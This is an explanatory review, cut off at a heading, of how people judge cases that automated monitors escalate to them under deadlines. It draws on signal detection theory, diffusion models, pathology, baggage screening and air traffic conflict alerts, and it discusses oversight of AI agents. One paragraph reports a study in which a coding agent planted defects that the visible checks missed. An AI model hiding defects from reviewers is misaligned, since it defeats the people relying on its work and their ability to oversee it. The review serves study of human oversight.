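# How well people decide when automated monitors escalate to them under time pressure

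## What an escalation review is and how its quality is measured

An escalation review is a person's decision, before a deadline, on a case that an automated monitor has passed to them. The monitor checks a stream of activity and flags any case that meets its criteria. Aviation and medicine usually call the flag an alert. Air traffic controllers make such decisions when software warns that two aircraft are converging, and doctors make them when a prescribing system flags a dose. Content moderators, trading supervisors and people who oversee AI agents make them too. The reviewer looks at the case and either stops it or lets it go ahead. If the reviewer doesn't decide by the deadline, a default action follows, such as letting a payment through or keeping an account frozen.

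When nobody reviews a flag in time, the flagged action is approved or blocked according to the system's default, so a team that has fallen behind is still deciding cases it hasn't looked at.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes real-time oversight as work in which a person can halt or override a single output before it causes harm. This is distinct from the slower work of monitoring a system's aggregate behavior and retraining or redesigning it. In the paper, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. That seems the right test, but it can't be applied to a single decision, so in practice measurement starts with whether individual decisions were right or wrong.

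### Ability and threshold

A reviewer makes a correct stop by stopping a dangerous case and a correct approval by letting a safe one through. Stopping a safe case is a false stop. A dangerous case that goes ahead is a miss, whether the reviewer approved it or the monitor never flagged it. A false alarm is the monitor's error of flagging a safe case. A nuisance alert is harder to classify because it is correct by the monitor's rules but gives the reviewer no useful information, such as a warning about a conflict that the controller has already resolved.

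The share of dangerous cases that the reviewer stops is the detection rate. On its own it means little, since a reviewer who stops everything scores 100%. Signal detection theory deals with this by splitting performance into an ability to tell dangerous cases from safe ones and a threshold for stopping. Suppose each case leaves the reviewer with an impression of danger, somewhere on a scale. Dangerous cases score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. Ability, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, in units of the spread within each group. The threshold, c, is the point on the scale at which the reviewer starts to stop things. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, calculate both from a person's record:

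d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of dangerous cases the person stops, F is the share of safe cases the person stops, and z converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve. A reviewer who stops 80% of dangerous cases and 20% of safe ones has a d′ of 1.68 and a neutral threshold of zero. Suppose the employer complains about interruptions, and the reviewer starts stopping only cases that look almost certainly dangerous. If the reviewer can still tell dangerous cases from safe ones equally well, d′ stays at 1.68. Reducing false stops to 1% of safe cases then reduces correct stops to 26% of dangerous ones, so the reviewer misses 74% of dangerous cases instead of 20%.

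Deadlines can affect both quantities. People who decide faster on the same evidence make more errors, which is called the speed-accuracy tradeoff. The diffusion model of fast choice explains this tradeoff by proposing that people accumulate evidence until it reaches a bound. Haste may also move the threshold.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied signal detection theory to an automated monitor that alerts a human one, in settings such as flight decks and power-plant control rooms. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, extended it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The theory fits real work imperfectly. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, point out that the standard version classifies every event as either signal or noise, but many escalated cases are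 somewhat dangerous. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008), in *The Complexity of Signal Detection*, add that air traffic controllers sometimes act without regard to the alert or wait for more information, so there is no single yes-or-no response to score.

### A million actions, a hundred of them dangerous

In a hypothetical stream of 1,000,000 actions, 100 are dangerous, so the base rate (the share of dangerous cases before any flag) is one in 10,000. The monitor flags 90% of the dangerous actions and 1% of the rest. It therefore raises 90 true flags and 9,999 false alarms, or 10,089 flags in all. Its precision, the share of flags that are real problems, is about 0.9%.

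The monitor in the example is good at telling faulty items from sound ones. Its d′ is 3.6, compared with 2.6 for the better of two alarms that Wiczorek and Meyer built for an experiment. That alarm was right nine times out of ten when it sounded. The difference in precision comes from the base rate. Half of the items in the experiment were faulty, and at that base rate the monitor in the example would have a precision of about 99%.

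A reviewer who clears every flag in this stream is right 99.1% of the time but stops nothing. The table compares this reviewer with others.

| Reviewer | Dangerous cases stopped (of 90) | Safe cases stopped (of 9,999) | Flags judged correctly | Flags approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clears everything | 0 | 0 | 99.1% | 100% |
| Examines each case (d′ = 1.68, neutral threshold) | 72 | 2,000 | 80.0% | 79.5% |
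| Same ability, stops only when nearly certain | 23 | 100 | 98.3% | 98.8% |
| Stops one flag in five or so, at random | 18 | 2,053 | 78.9% | 79.5% |
| Never makes a mistake | 90 | 0 | 100% | 99.1% |

The reviewer who looks at nothing has much higher accuracy than the one who stops 72 dangerous actions. The approval rate can't distinguish careful examination from chance, because both produce a rate of 79.5%. Override rates have the same defect. An override is a decision to proceed despite an alert, so here it is the same as an approval, and the perfect reviewer overrides 99.1% of flags. An override rate of 99% can therefore reflect either excellent judgment applied to poor flags or no judgment at all.

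The arithmetic also doesn't settle which threshold is best. Unlike the reviewer's ability, the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Stopping every flagged action means 111 false stops for each dangerous action prevented, which is absurd for spam but possibly acceptable for a release of toxic gas.

Confidence is also a poor guide to review quality. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes planted a defect the visible checks did not catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They resolved 28 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of the 43 failures they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Keystroke rate and cursor travel did not distinguish success from failure either. Time did differ, with participants spending 10.8 minutes on resolved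 defects and 5.8 on missed ones, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

### Measurements that can detect judgment

Airports have used planted test cases the longest. Their software projects a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener catches it. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1,199,838 of these events from 728 screeners at one European airport. About 100 planted images per screener were enough for a rough ranking (a reliability of 0.7), as long as the images were hard enough. Decisions that affect a person's job call for a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 planted images on average. The scores also predicted results on covert tests, in which an auditor tries to carry a prohibited item through the checkpoint. A screener's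 odds of passing were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in score.

One weakness of the method is that planted images can overstate how well screeners perform. In the same data, screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests and a larger share of the projected ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked working screeners to rate 600 projected images, and 34% showed either a visible artifact or an implausible scene. Officers also learn to recognize covert tests. According to the US Transportation Security Administration's page on *Covert Testing*, testers start over with harder methods once officers consistently spot the old ones. Planting also makes targets more common, and people catch common targets more often than rare ones. At Buser's airport, 2.9% of the images contained a plant,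 so the plants may have produced some of the vigilance they were meant to measure. Finally, testers need to include cases known to be safe and count false stops, because hits alone don't show whether a screener is better at recognizing threats or just quicker to stop a bag.

Another approach is to judge decisions by what happens afterwards. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar tracks around 497 alerts to determine which alerts were true, whether the aircraft changed course and whether they came too close. This approach captures real cases under real pressure, which planted tests don't fully reproduce. But the decision alters the outcome. If a controller turns an aircraft, nobody sees the path it would have flown, and if a reviewer blocks a payment, nobody sees whether it would have proved fraudulent. Later outcomes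 are therefore most informative about approvals, and only when somebody notices the harm.

In blind re-review, experienced people with ample time judge the same case without knowing what the first reviewer decided. Of the available methods, it comes closest to isolating the effect of haste, provided the second reviewers see only what the first one could see. It is expensive, and experts with the same training may share blind spots. Expert review can still greatly change the assessment of a monitor. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), specialists reviewed 315 conflict alerts from eleven months of West African upper-airspace traffic and classed 313 of them as false. This is strong evidence against the alarm, but two true alerts are too few to estimate the controllers' detection rate.

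### Four ways for a review to fail

Automation bias is following an automated aid's recommendation, or taking its silence to mean that nothing is wrong, despite available contrary evidence. The usual definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes from Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, covers omission errors (the aid misses a problem and so does the person) and commission errors (the person obeys a wrong instruction). In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Mosier's collaborator Skitka tested for both in 80 students doing a simulated flying task. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Aided students also followed 3.92 of six wrong instructions, even though they knew their gauges were always accurate and guessed that the aid's instructions were right only 82% of the time (the true figure was 94%). They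 still did better over all 100 events than the students without the aid. Expertise helps only somewhat. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions cut very experienced radiologists' correct mammogram ratings from 82.3% to 45.5%.

The cry-wolf effect is the opposite problem, in which earlier false alerts make people respond to true ones late or not at all. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote the first book on the effect, *Cry Wolf* (1984). Wiczorek and Meyer trace the problem to fail-safe design, in which engineers set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything. Evidence of the effect has to come from how people respond to true alerts, since ignoring false ones is not itself evidence and may be sensible.

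Context loss is the gap between what the reviewer knows and what someone who had followed the case from the start would know. The classic source is Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983). As Dissanayake and colleagues summarize it, automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the experience they need to step in. Giving reviewers more background does not reliably close the gap. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that a view of an AI agent's steps gave people useful context but could also give them reasons to rely on the agent too much.

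Rubber-stamping is approving without examining the case, so the decision carries no information. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), calls human involvement "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, which excludes symbolic involvement. In signal detection terms, a rubber-stamper has a d′ of zero, meaning they are equally likely to approve dangerous and safe cases. The random reviewer in the table also has a d′ of zero, despite appearing much more active.

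### Seeing everything, or only what the monitor flags

Some reviewers approve every action, as users of coding agents such as Claude Code may do command by command, while others see only flagged cases. In the example, a person who checks all million actions sees one dangerous action every 10,000 cases and, at ten seconds each, needs about 2,800 hours. A person who checks only the flags sees one every 112 cases and needs 28 hours, but can stop at most 90 of the 100 dangerous actions.

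Having a person review every item does not guarantee that they add anything. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, 80 students sorted every item themselves, with up to 20 seconds for each. Unaided, they had a d′ of 1.79. With the better alarm, whose own d′ was 2.6, they reached 2.0, so the alarm would have done better without them. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right raised their d′ to 2.5, still below that of the alarm alone. A weak alarm, with a d′ of 1.05, lowered theirs to 1.6. These students were judging the lengths of bars, and real reviewers often have information that the monitor lacks, but a reviewer's score still needs to be compared with the monitor's own.

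Organizations can also combine the two arrangements. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food-assistance program, compares reviewing only AI-flagged cases with a mix that adds ordinary checks of unflagged ones. If the AI catches every error it is capable of detecting, 21 jurisdictions reach the target with flagged-only review and 27 with the mix, because ordinary checks can find types of error that the AI cannot. If the AI catches fewer errors, the counts are 17 and 25. The simulation assumes that 80% of flags are real errors and that errors are common enough for ordinary checks to find. Dangerous actions are much rarer among the million actions, where the monitoryields 989,911 unflagged actions and only 10 of them are dangerous. A random check of 10,000 unflagged actions would include at least one dangerous action about one time in ten.

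## What deadlines do to judgment in experiments

Reviewing the 10,089 flags in the million-action example takes 28 hours at ten seconds each. Cutting the time to five seconds each reduces the total to 14 hours, but the reviewer makes more mistakes. The diffusion model quantifies this tradeoff between speed and accuracy for quick choices between two options. It also gives a way to think about what happens when a hurried person sees an automated recommendation.

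### Evidence, boundaries and head starts

In the diffusion model, a person looking at a case takes in noisy evidence and keeps a running total. The total drifts toward the right answer at an average rate v, while noise of size s knocks it back and forth. The person answers when the total reaches either of two boundaries, one for "stop" and one for "approve". Clear cases and skilled reviewers both mean a high v. Caution means boundaries that are far apart. If the total starts midway, at a distance a from each boundary, then:

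error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av/s²)

When v and s are both 1 and the boundaries are at a distance of 1, the person makes 12% errors and takes 0.76 units of time on average. Halving the distance cuts the time to 0.23 and raises errors to 27%. Doubling it to 2 cuts errors to 1.8% but raises the time to 1.93. Most of the accuracy is gained early, so a deadline that shortens a long decision adds far fewer errors than one that shortens a decision that was already short.

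In *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, Bogacz, Brown and colleagues show that for such choices, no other use of the same evidence reaches a given accuracy sooner than this procedure. They also prove that there is always a best tradeoff between speed and accuracy for someone who wants the most correct answers per unit of time. That goal is reasonable in a laboratory game but suits escalation review badly, because the only loss it counts from a miss is the time spent on it.

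The model can represent a recommendation as a starting point nearer to one boundary, so less evidence is needed to reach that answer. *Duration discrimination*, which applies the model to judgments of time, treats such a starting point as a bias that exists before any evidence arrives. The table gives the error rates when advice moves the starting point by 0.25.

| Where the total starts | Errors, boundaries at 1 | Errors, boundaries at 0.5 |
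|---|---|---|
| Midway | 12% | 27% |
| 0.25 nearer the right answer | 6% | 10% |
| 0.25 nearer the wrong answer | 21% | 54% |

The same head start matters more to someone in a hurry, because it covers half the distance to the boundary instead of a quarter. Advice that is right nine times in ten cuts the patient person's overall errors from 12% to 8% and the hasty person's from 27% to 15%. But when the advice is wrong, the hasty person follows it more than half the time. Deadlines should therefore increase both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. In one set of simulated drone searches, people under time pressure did rely more on an automated aid, which helped when the aid was reliable and hurt when it wasn't.

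A low base rate also shifts the starting point. To make the fewest errors, a person should start nearer the likelier answer by (s²/2v)·ln(odds), where the odds are the ratio of that answer's probability to the other's. Among flags with a precision of 0.9%, safe cases outnumber dangerous ones 111 to one, so the ideal starting point is 2.36 units toward "approve", which is past a boundary at 1. A reviewer who minded both kinds of error equally would therefore be right to approve every flag without looking. Looking makes sense only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false stop, or 41 times as bad for a hurried reviewer with boundaries at 0.5. Some rubber-stamping may therefore be a sensible response to a queue in which few flags are dangerous.

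All of this applies best to choices that take a second or two. The model assumes one steady stream of evidence and treats the time spent on everything else as fixed. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* divides response time into taking in the stimulus, deciding, and making the movement. A reviewer with four minutes opens a log, forms a theory, drops it and looks for something else. They may find nothing useful for three minutes and then find the evidence in a single line. A deadline does different damage here, because the decisive line may be in a log that nobody had time to open, and the formulas can't be used to estimate how often that happens. The idea of a head start probably still applies to longer reviews.

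### Advice under a countdown

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which people recruited online used logical rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. In the larger experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with a clock that counted down from 60 seconds on every puzzle. When the clock ran out, its digits turned red and went negative, but nothing else happened.

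Under even this mild pressure, people without the AI sped up from 86 seconds per puzzle to 44, and their accuracy fell from 66% to 51% (a second-best medicine counted as half right). People who saw a recommendation alongside the puzzle sped up about as much, from 76 seconds to 41, and their accuracy fell only from 77% to 74%. But they also followed wrong or second-best recommendations 59% of the time, up from 41%. An employer who tracked only overall accuracy would hardly have noticed this change, because most of the recommendations were good.

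Other participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. Under time pressure, they followed 44% of the poor recommendations, a smaller share than participants who saw the recommendation first, but they took 55 seconds per puzzle, which was 14 seconds longer. Answering first seems to be most useful for people who rely heavily on the AI. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues split participants by how often they accepted poor advice. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the more reliant half scored 55% when the recommendation came first and 70% when they answered first. The less reliant half did about equally well in either order.

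The smaller experiment, with 159 people, found no reliable increase in acceptance of poor advice under time pressure. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a clock, and those who had worked against the clock kept up their pace after it was removed. If reviewers at work behave the same way, someone who has just cleared a backlog may keep deciding too fast when work is quiet.

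*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) tested whether more time helps people move away from an AI's wrong suggestion. Participants predicted students' performance and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, and they could not move on early. The experimenters told them that the AI was 85% accurate, but it was right on only 66.5% of the test cases. The experimenters also planted cases in which the AI was wrong and the participant knew enough to see it. People with more time moved further from the wrong prediction, which is consistent with the head-start account.

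The results for professionals were less clear. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who work in pathology, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate shown. Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. Without the AI, the countdown raised the average error from 13.6 percentage points to 15.3. With the AI, the average error was 11.7 without the countdown and 12.2 with it, a difference small enough to be chance.

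Rosbach and colleagues looked for automation bias by checking whether each estimate fell above or below 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. In 38 of 560 aided estimates, someone who had been on the correct side in the first round followed the AI to the wrong one. Half of these reversals happened under the countdown. Time pressure still increased the AI's influence. When the researchers modeled each final estimate as a blend of the person's first estimate and the AI's, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown. The reversals made under the countdown also had larger errors, averaging 27.8 points instead of 19.4.

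The tie at 19 is weaker evidence than it looks, because counts this small could easily hide a real increase of four percentage points. There was also no second round without the AI, so some of the 38 may be pathologists disagreeing with their own earlier judgments, which is common in this task. In their first report on the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) add that real pressure in pathology comes from the volume of specimens, not from a timer on each one.

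In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both photos were of the same person. After answering, participants saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their answer without seeing the faces again. First answers were right about 63% of the time after two seconds and 68% after ten. Final answers were right 77.6% and 79.8% of the time, so the system helped hurried people more. Participants would have scored 92.3% if they had always agreed with the system.

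People changed their answers more often after a two-second look than after a ten-second one, on 17.7% of pairs against 14.8%. This may not reflect greater trust, because hurried people made more mistakes and so an accurate system disagreed with them more often. On the pairs the system got wrong, its answer cut their accuracy by 44% after two seconds and 31% after ten, but this difference was not statistically significant, and each viewing time included only two such pairs. Confidence made a clearer difference: when the system was wrong, participants who had been guessing switched to its answer 33% of the time, compared with 6.7% for those who had been "definitely" sure. If deadlines make people less confident, they could also make them more likely to accept bad advice.

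*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) found no sign that time pressure made people rely more on an automated aid. Its 45 novice participants searched X-ray images for guns and knives by moving a small window across each bag, with five or ten seconds to finish. For half of the bags, they had an aid that was right 85% of the time. Accuracy was 90.4% with ten seconds and 83.7% with five, and the aid did not reduce this loss. Participants did slightly better without the aid, so they had little reason to rely on it.

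Here the deadline reduced people's ability to tell armed bags from harmless ones, from 2.81 to 1.96 on a signal detection measure, and made them more reluctant to call a threat. Misses rose by 9.4 percentage points and false stops by 4. Part of this may be because the experiment counted a bag as safe when time ran out. Advice on its own seems to have a narrower effect. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk, 2026), recommendations shifted people's decision threshold but had no significant effect on their ability to discriminate.

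The hurried screeners also uncovered less of the image before declaring a bag safe, and they relied more on where they expected weapons to be. Within each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. People with five seconds found weapons there 4.8 percentage points more often than elsewhere, while people with ten seconds did equally well everywhere. Favoring the likeliest area is reasonable when time is short, but someone who knows where screeners look could hide a weapon elsewhere.

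The effect of time pressure also depends on when in a decision it occurs. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, had people answer, see an AI's suggestion and then reconsider. Less time for the first look had no consistent effect on reliance, but less time to reconsider usually made people follow the AI less, since they tended to keep their first answer. Two further luggage experiments, with 4.5 or 9 seconds per bag, varied whether advice came before or after people inspected the bag themselves. Having less time hurt the performance of people without the aid either way, but hurt those with it only when the advice came first.

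People short of time may keep whatever answer is already in front of them, which would explain many of these results. That answer is the machine's recommendation if it came first, or their own if they had already committed to one. The pathologists' results don't fit neatly, since the AI's estimate was on the screen as they judged and the number of reversals still didn't rise. The ten-second countdown may also have been tolerable because pathologists normally do this task at a glance.

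*Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance on AI "robust", citing Swaroop, Rosbach and Hua among others. It uses this effect to test a proposed measure of how much programmers rely on AI tools, checking whether the measure scores 20 people given one hour higher than 20 given four. The cited experiments do support an increase in overall reliance, but only the larger alien experiment clearly found more acceptance of wrong advice, which is what matters for catching a monitor's mistakes.

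### Dangers that almost never appear

Dangerous cases are common in most laboratory tasks. Half of Hua's pairs showed two different people and half of Rieger's bags held a weapon, whereas a real queue may contain one dangerous case in a hundred or in a million. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools among overlapping objects in artificial images that resembled X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

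The main explanation is that people learn how long to keep looking, and they give up sooner if nearly every search finds nothing. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) name early quitting as a particular danger for naval operators who check sonar scans of the sea floor for threats and may get through an entire dataset without encountering one. An automated cue can make the problem worse, because an operator who has checked the highlighted spot may assume that nothing else is there.

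The rarity of threats seems to affect people's willingness to report one more than their ability to detect one. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* put weapons in half of its images and argued that a different share would change response bias but not detection ability. This design is fine for comparing one aid with another, but miss rates from such experiments probably underestimate those at a checkpoint, where rare threats and a long line of passengers both push screeners to stop looking early.

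Some of the effect may come from pressing a key too quickly. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff reported in 2007 that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last response, which suggests they had pressed "nothing here" out of habit and noticed at once. Wolfe's group then found that people still missed many targets in harder searches, even with a correction button. An undo option is easy to add, though, and making approval final on the first click removes that chance to fix mistakes without any benefit in return.

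The weapon images that airports plant in scans of real bags also offset the rarity of real threats, because they change what screeners expect. If one bag in a million held a real bomb, a screener would have almost no reason to expect one in the next bag. At the airport Buser studied, one bag in 34 had a planted image, and the software shows screeners right away whether they caught it.

The same method would work on the queue of 10,089 flags. Mixing in 2,000 planted dangerous actions would raise the dangerous share from 0.9% to 17% and add about five and a half hours of work at ten seconds each. In the diffusion model, the ideal starting point for a reviewer who minds both errors equally would move from 2.36 to 0.78, back inside a boundary at 1, so examining the flags would be worthwhile again. But if prevalence changes reviewers' threshold for stopping an action and not their ability to tell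 dangerous from safe, reviewers who catch more real dangers will also stop more safe cases.

### Experts who decide fast

The best evidence for fast judgment comes from people with long experience. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders about decisions they had made at fires and found, contrary to his expectation, that they usually hadn't compared options. They had recognized the fire as a familiar kind, so they knew what to watch for, what should happen next and which action usually works. A commander would then imagine carrying out that action. If it seemed to work, the crew did it. If it didn't, the commander adjusted it or went on to the next most typical action.

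Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. It is quick because it skips the comparison, and it allows for correction because a commander who sees a fire behave unexpectedly can tell that the first reading was wrong. In the diffusion model, expertise raises v, the rate of gathering evidence. Someone who gathers evidence twice as fast can halve the boundaries and still make only 12% errors, in 0.19 units of time. A novice needs 0.76 units to be as accurate. On this view, slowing an expert down to a novice's pace adds accuracy that the expert may not need.

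Chess lets researchers measure how time pressure affects decisions. Roberta Calderwood, Klein and Beth Crandall compared games at normal speed with blitz games, in which players had about six seconds per move. They found that strong players' moves were only slightly worse in blitz, while weaker players' moves suffered more. Bruce Burns (2004) found that results in blitz tournaments, where players have less than 5% of the normal time, accounted for up to 81% of the differences in skill between players. So most of a strong player's advantage seems to be available within seconds.

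Burns's figure is about ranking, however, and everyone could play worse at blitz and still finish in the same order. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst checked grandmasters' games with a computer and found more serious blunders in rapid games than in slow ones. A chess player can accept this because the opponent is short of time too, but nothing similar offsets the mistakes of a reviewer answering a flag.

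Expertise protects some professionals much less against time pressure. Trained facial examiners are usually better than the public at matching faces, but in an experiment reviewed by Hua and colleagues, both examiners and novices lost accuracy when they had two seconds instead of 30. The pathologists lost only 1.7 points of accuracy with a ten-second limit, but this doesn't clearly support Klein, because their unhurried estimates were already off by 13.6 points. Experts may lose little accuracy when rushed because their quick judgments are good, or because extra time does little to improve poor ones.

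In a 2009 paper, Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who was known for studying errors of intuition, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's judgment. The environment has to be regular enough that the cues a person sees predict what will happen, and the person needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn which cues those are. Without both, someone with years of experience can be fast and confident but no better than a beginner. They also agreed that feeling certain doesn't show that the conditions hold.

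Chess meets both conditions. The whole position is on the board, and players usually suffer for a bad move within the same game. Fires follow physical laws, and a commander sees within minutes whether the water is working. Estimating the percentage of tumor cells seems to meet the conditions much less well. Counting the cells by hand takes too long for routine work, so pathologists seldom learn the true percentage. A passport officer who waves through an impostor may never find out. In the pathology experiment, people with more years in the field still gave the AI's estimates less weight, but relying less on an adviser only helps people whose own judgment is good.

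People who review escalated cases seldom find out how their decisions turned out. They also get less practice, as Bainbridge warned, and the cases a monitor escalates are often unusual ones, which are the hardest to recognize as a familiar type. Planted cases can show reviewers how they did, but that solves only part of the problem. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, immediate feedback helped students use a good alarm, but even after 200 trials it did not stop them from following one that was less accurate than they were. The session lasted about an hour, which is very little practice compared with the years behind a fire commander's judgment.

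## Air traffic controllers answering conflict alerts

Air traffic controllers come fairly close to meeting Klein and Kahneman's conditions for trustworthy intuition. Aircraft move in regular ways, and a controller who turns one away from another can see within a minute or two whether the turn has worked. Controllers look for conflicts themselves, but an automated monitor also tracks the traffic and raises a conflict alert when it calculates that two aircraft will soon be closer together than the rules allow. The controller may then have little more than a minute to keep them apart.

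### How radar tracks become an alert

The separation minimum is the distance that the rules require between aircraft. *The Impact of Alerting Design on Air Traffic Controllers' Response* (Kearney, Li and Lin, 2016) simulated Irish approach airspace, where aircraft have to be at least 1,000 feet apart vertically or three nautical miles apart horizontally. Farther from airports, the horizontal minimum is usually five nautical miles.

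Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, describe the logic that American alert systems share. The software projects each aircraft's path forward as far as a set look-ahead time. If two projected paths come within the minimum at any point, the alert activates. For two aircraft flying straight, the horizontal distance between them after t seconds is:

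distance = |r + vt|

Here r is the position of one aircraft relative to the other, and v is its relative velocity. The software must also check altitude, because two aircraft are in conflict only if they are too close both horizontally and vertically.

Suppose two jets at the same altitude approach each other head-on at 480 knots each, so the gap between them shrinks by 16 miles a minute. With a look-ahead time of 75 seconds and a minimum separation of five miles, the alert activates when they are 25 miles apart. If nobody acts, they breach the five-mile minimum 75 seconds later and collide 19 seconds after that.

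To answer a conflict alert, a controller has to notice it, read both aircraft's altitudes, choose a remedy and radio it to a pilot, who then has to acknowledge it and maneuver. In earlier research cited by Allendoerfer and colleagues, a radio exchange about a maneuver took 10.8 seconds on average, and an aircraft set up for landing needed another 10 to 12 seconds to level off and start climbing. They conclude that a response needs at least 20 seconds to have any effect.

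A longer look-ahead time gives controllers more time to respond but produces more false alarms, because the projection leaves out what the pilots are about to do. For example, a controller may know that an aircraft will turn 20 degrees in 12 seconds, but the software doesn't account for the turn. A shorter look-ahead time would avoid a false alert in that case but leave less time to deal with a real conflict. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021), in *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control*, describe a similar problem with curved approaches to parallel runways. Two aircraft can point almost straight at each other partway through their turns, which sets off an alert. The alert is correct under the system's rules, but controllers may regard it as false because both aircraft will keep turning.

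The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, requires controllers to assess a conflict alert without delay and take appropriate action. That can mean giving a pilot a new heading or altitude, issuing a traffic advisory that tells the pilot where the other aircraft is, or doing nothing. If the controller does nothing, both aircraft carry on, although the pilots may still receive instructions to climb or descend from collision-avoidance equipment in the cockpit.

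### What controllers did about 607 conflict alerts

The FAA asked for the study by Allendoerfer and colleagues after a midair collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006. In both cases, controllers seemed to have missed an alert or responded to it badly. That year, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, reported the same pattern in 11 investigations.

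The researchers obtained alert logs containing 36,705 conflict alerts from 22 facilities. They chose certain sectors and hours, mostly those with the most alerts, and listened to radio and intercom recordings from the five minutes before and after each alert. This gave them 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings, which activate when an aircraft is heading below the safe altitude for its area. The alerts and warnings came from en route centers, which handle aircraft between airports, and terminal facilities, which handle arrivals and departures.

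| Type of alert | Alerts examined | No response | Estimated share that were nuisance alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict, en route | 231 | 62% | 87% |
| Conflict, terminal | 376 | 44% | 81% |
| Low altitude, en route | 46 | 91% | 97% |
| Low altitude, terminal | 132 | 61% | 87% |

None of the alerts in the chosen hours, answered or not, involved an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller's failure to maintain the required separation. Those hours included 1,573 conflict alerts.

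Many of the unanswered alerts probably needed no answer. Of the aircraft in en route conflict alerts, 52% had some special status, such as military aircraft in reserved airspace, and controllers had agreed their movements beforehand. Also, 31% of en route conflict alerts lasted for only one radar update, or 12 seconds at most, which is too short for a response to have made any difference. But Allendoerfer and colleagues say some controllers may not have seen or heard the alert. Recordings can't distinguish these controllers from those who noticed an alert and dismissed it.

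Of the 394 aircraft that received a controller's response to a conflict, 67% received it before the alert activated. The median early advisory came 95 seconds before the alert. Controllers gave an advisory to over 90% of the 394 aircraft but told only about a third to change their heading, altitude, speed or route.

The estimates in the table's last column combine the two findings. En route, 62% of conflict alerts got no response. If controllers had already acted before 67% of the other 38%, another 25% of all alerts gave them no new information, for a total of 87%. For terminal facilities, the same calculation is 44% plus 67% of 56%, or a little over 81%.

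These are upper estimates. They use a percentage of aircraft, pooled across both kinds of facility, as if it were a percentage of alerts. They also count an alert as useless if the controller had already acted, though it might still show that the first action hadn't solved the problem. A year later, the same team used a stricter count in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), classing only unanswered alerts as unnecessary, which gives 62% en route and 44% in terminal facilities. Both counts rely heavily on sectors and hours with unusually many alerts, so rates elsewhere may differ.

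The lack of errors is reassuring, but 1,573 alerts are too few to rule out a rare failure. If the alerts were independent, the true rate could be as high as one error in about 525 alerts, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, the en route center in Atlanta, which logged 4,911 conflict alerts in 14 busy hours, would have had about nine errors in that time.

### Looking for a cry-wolf effect

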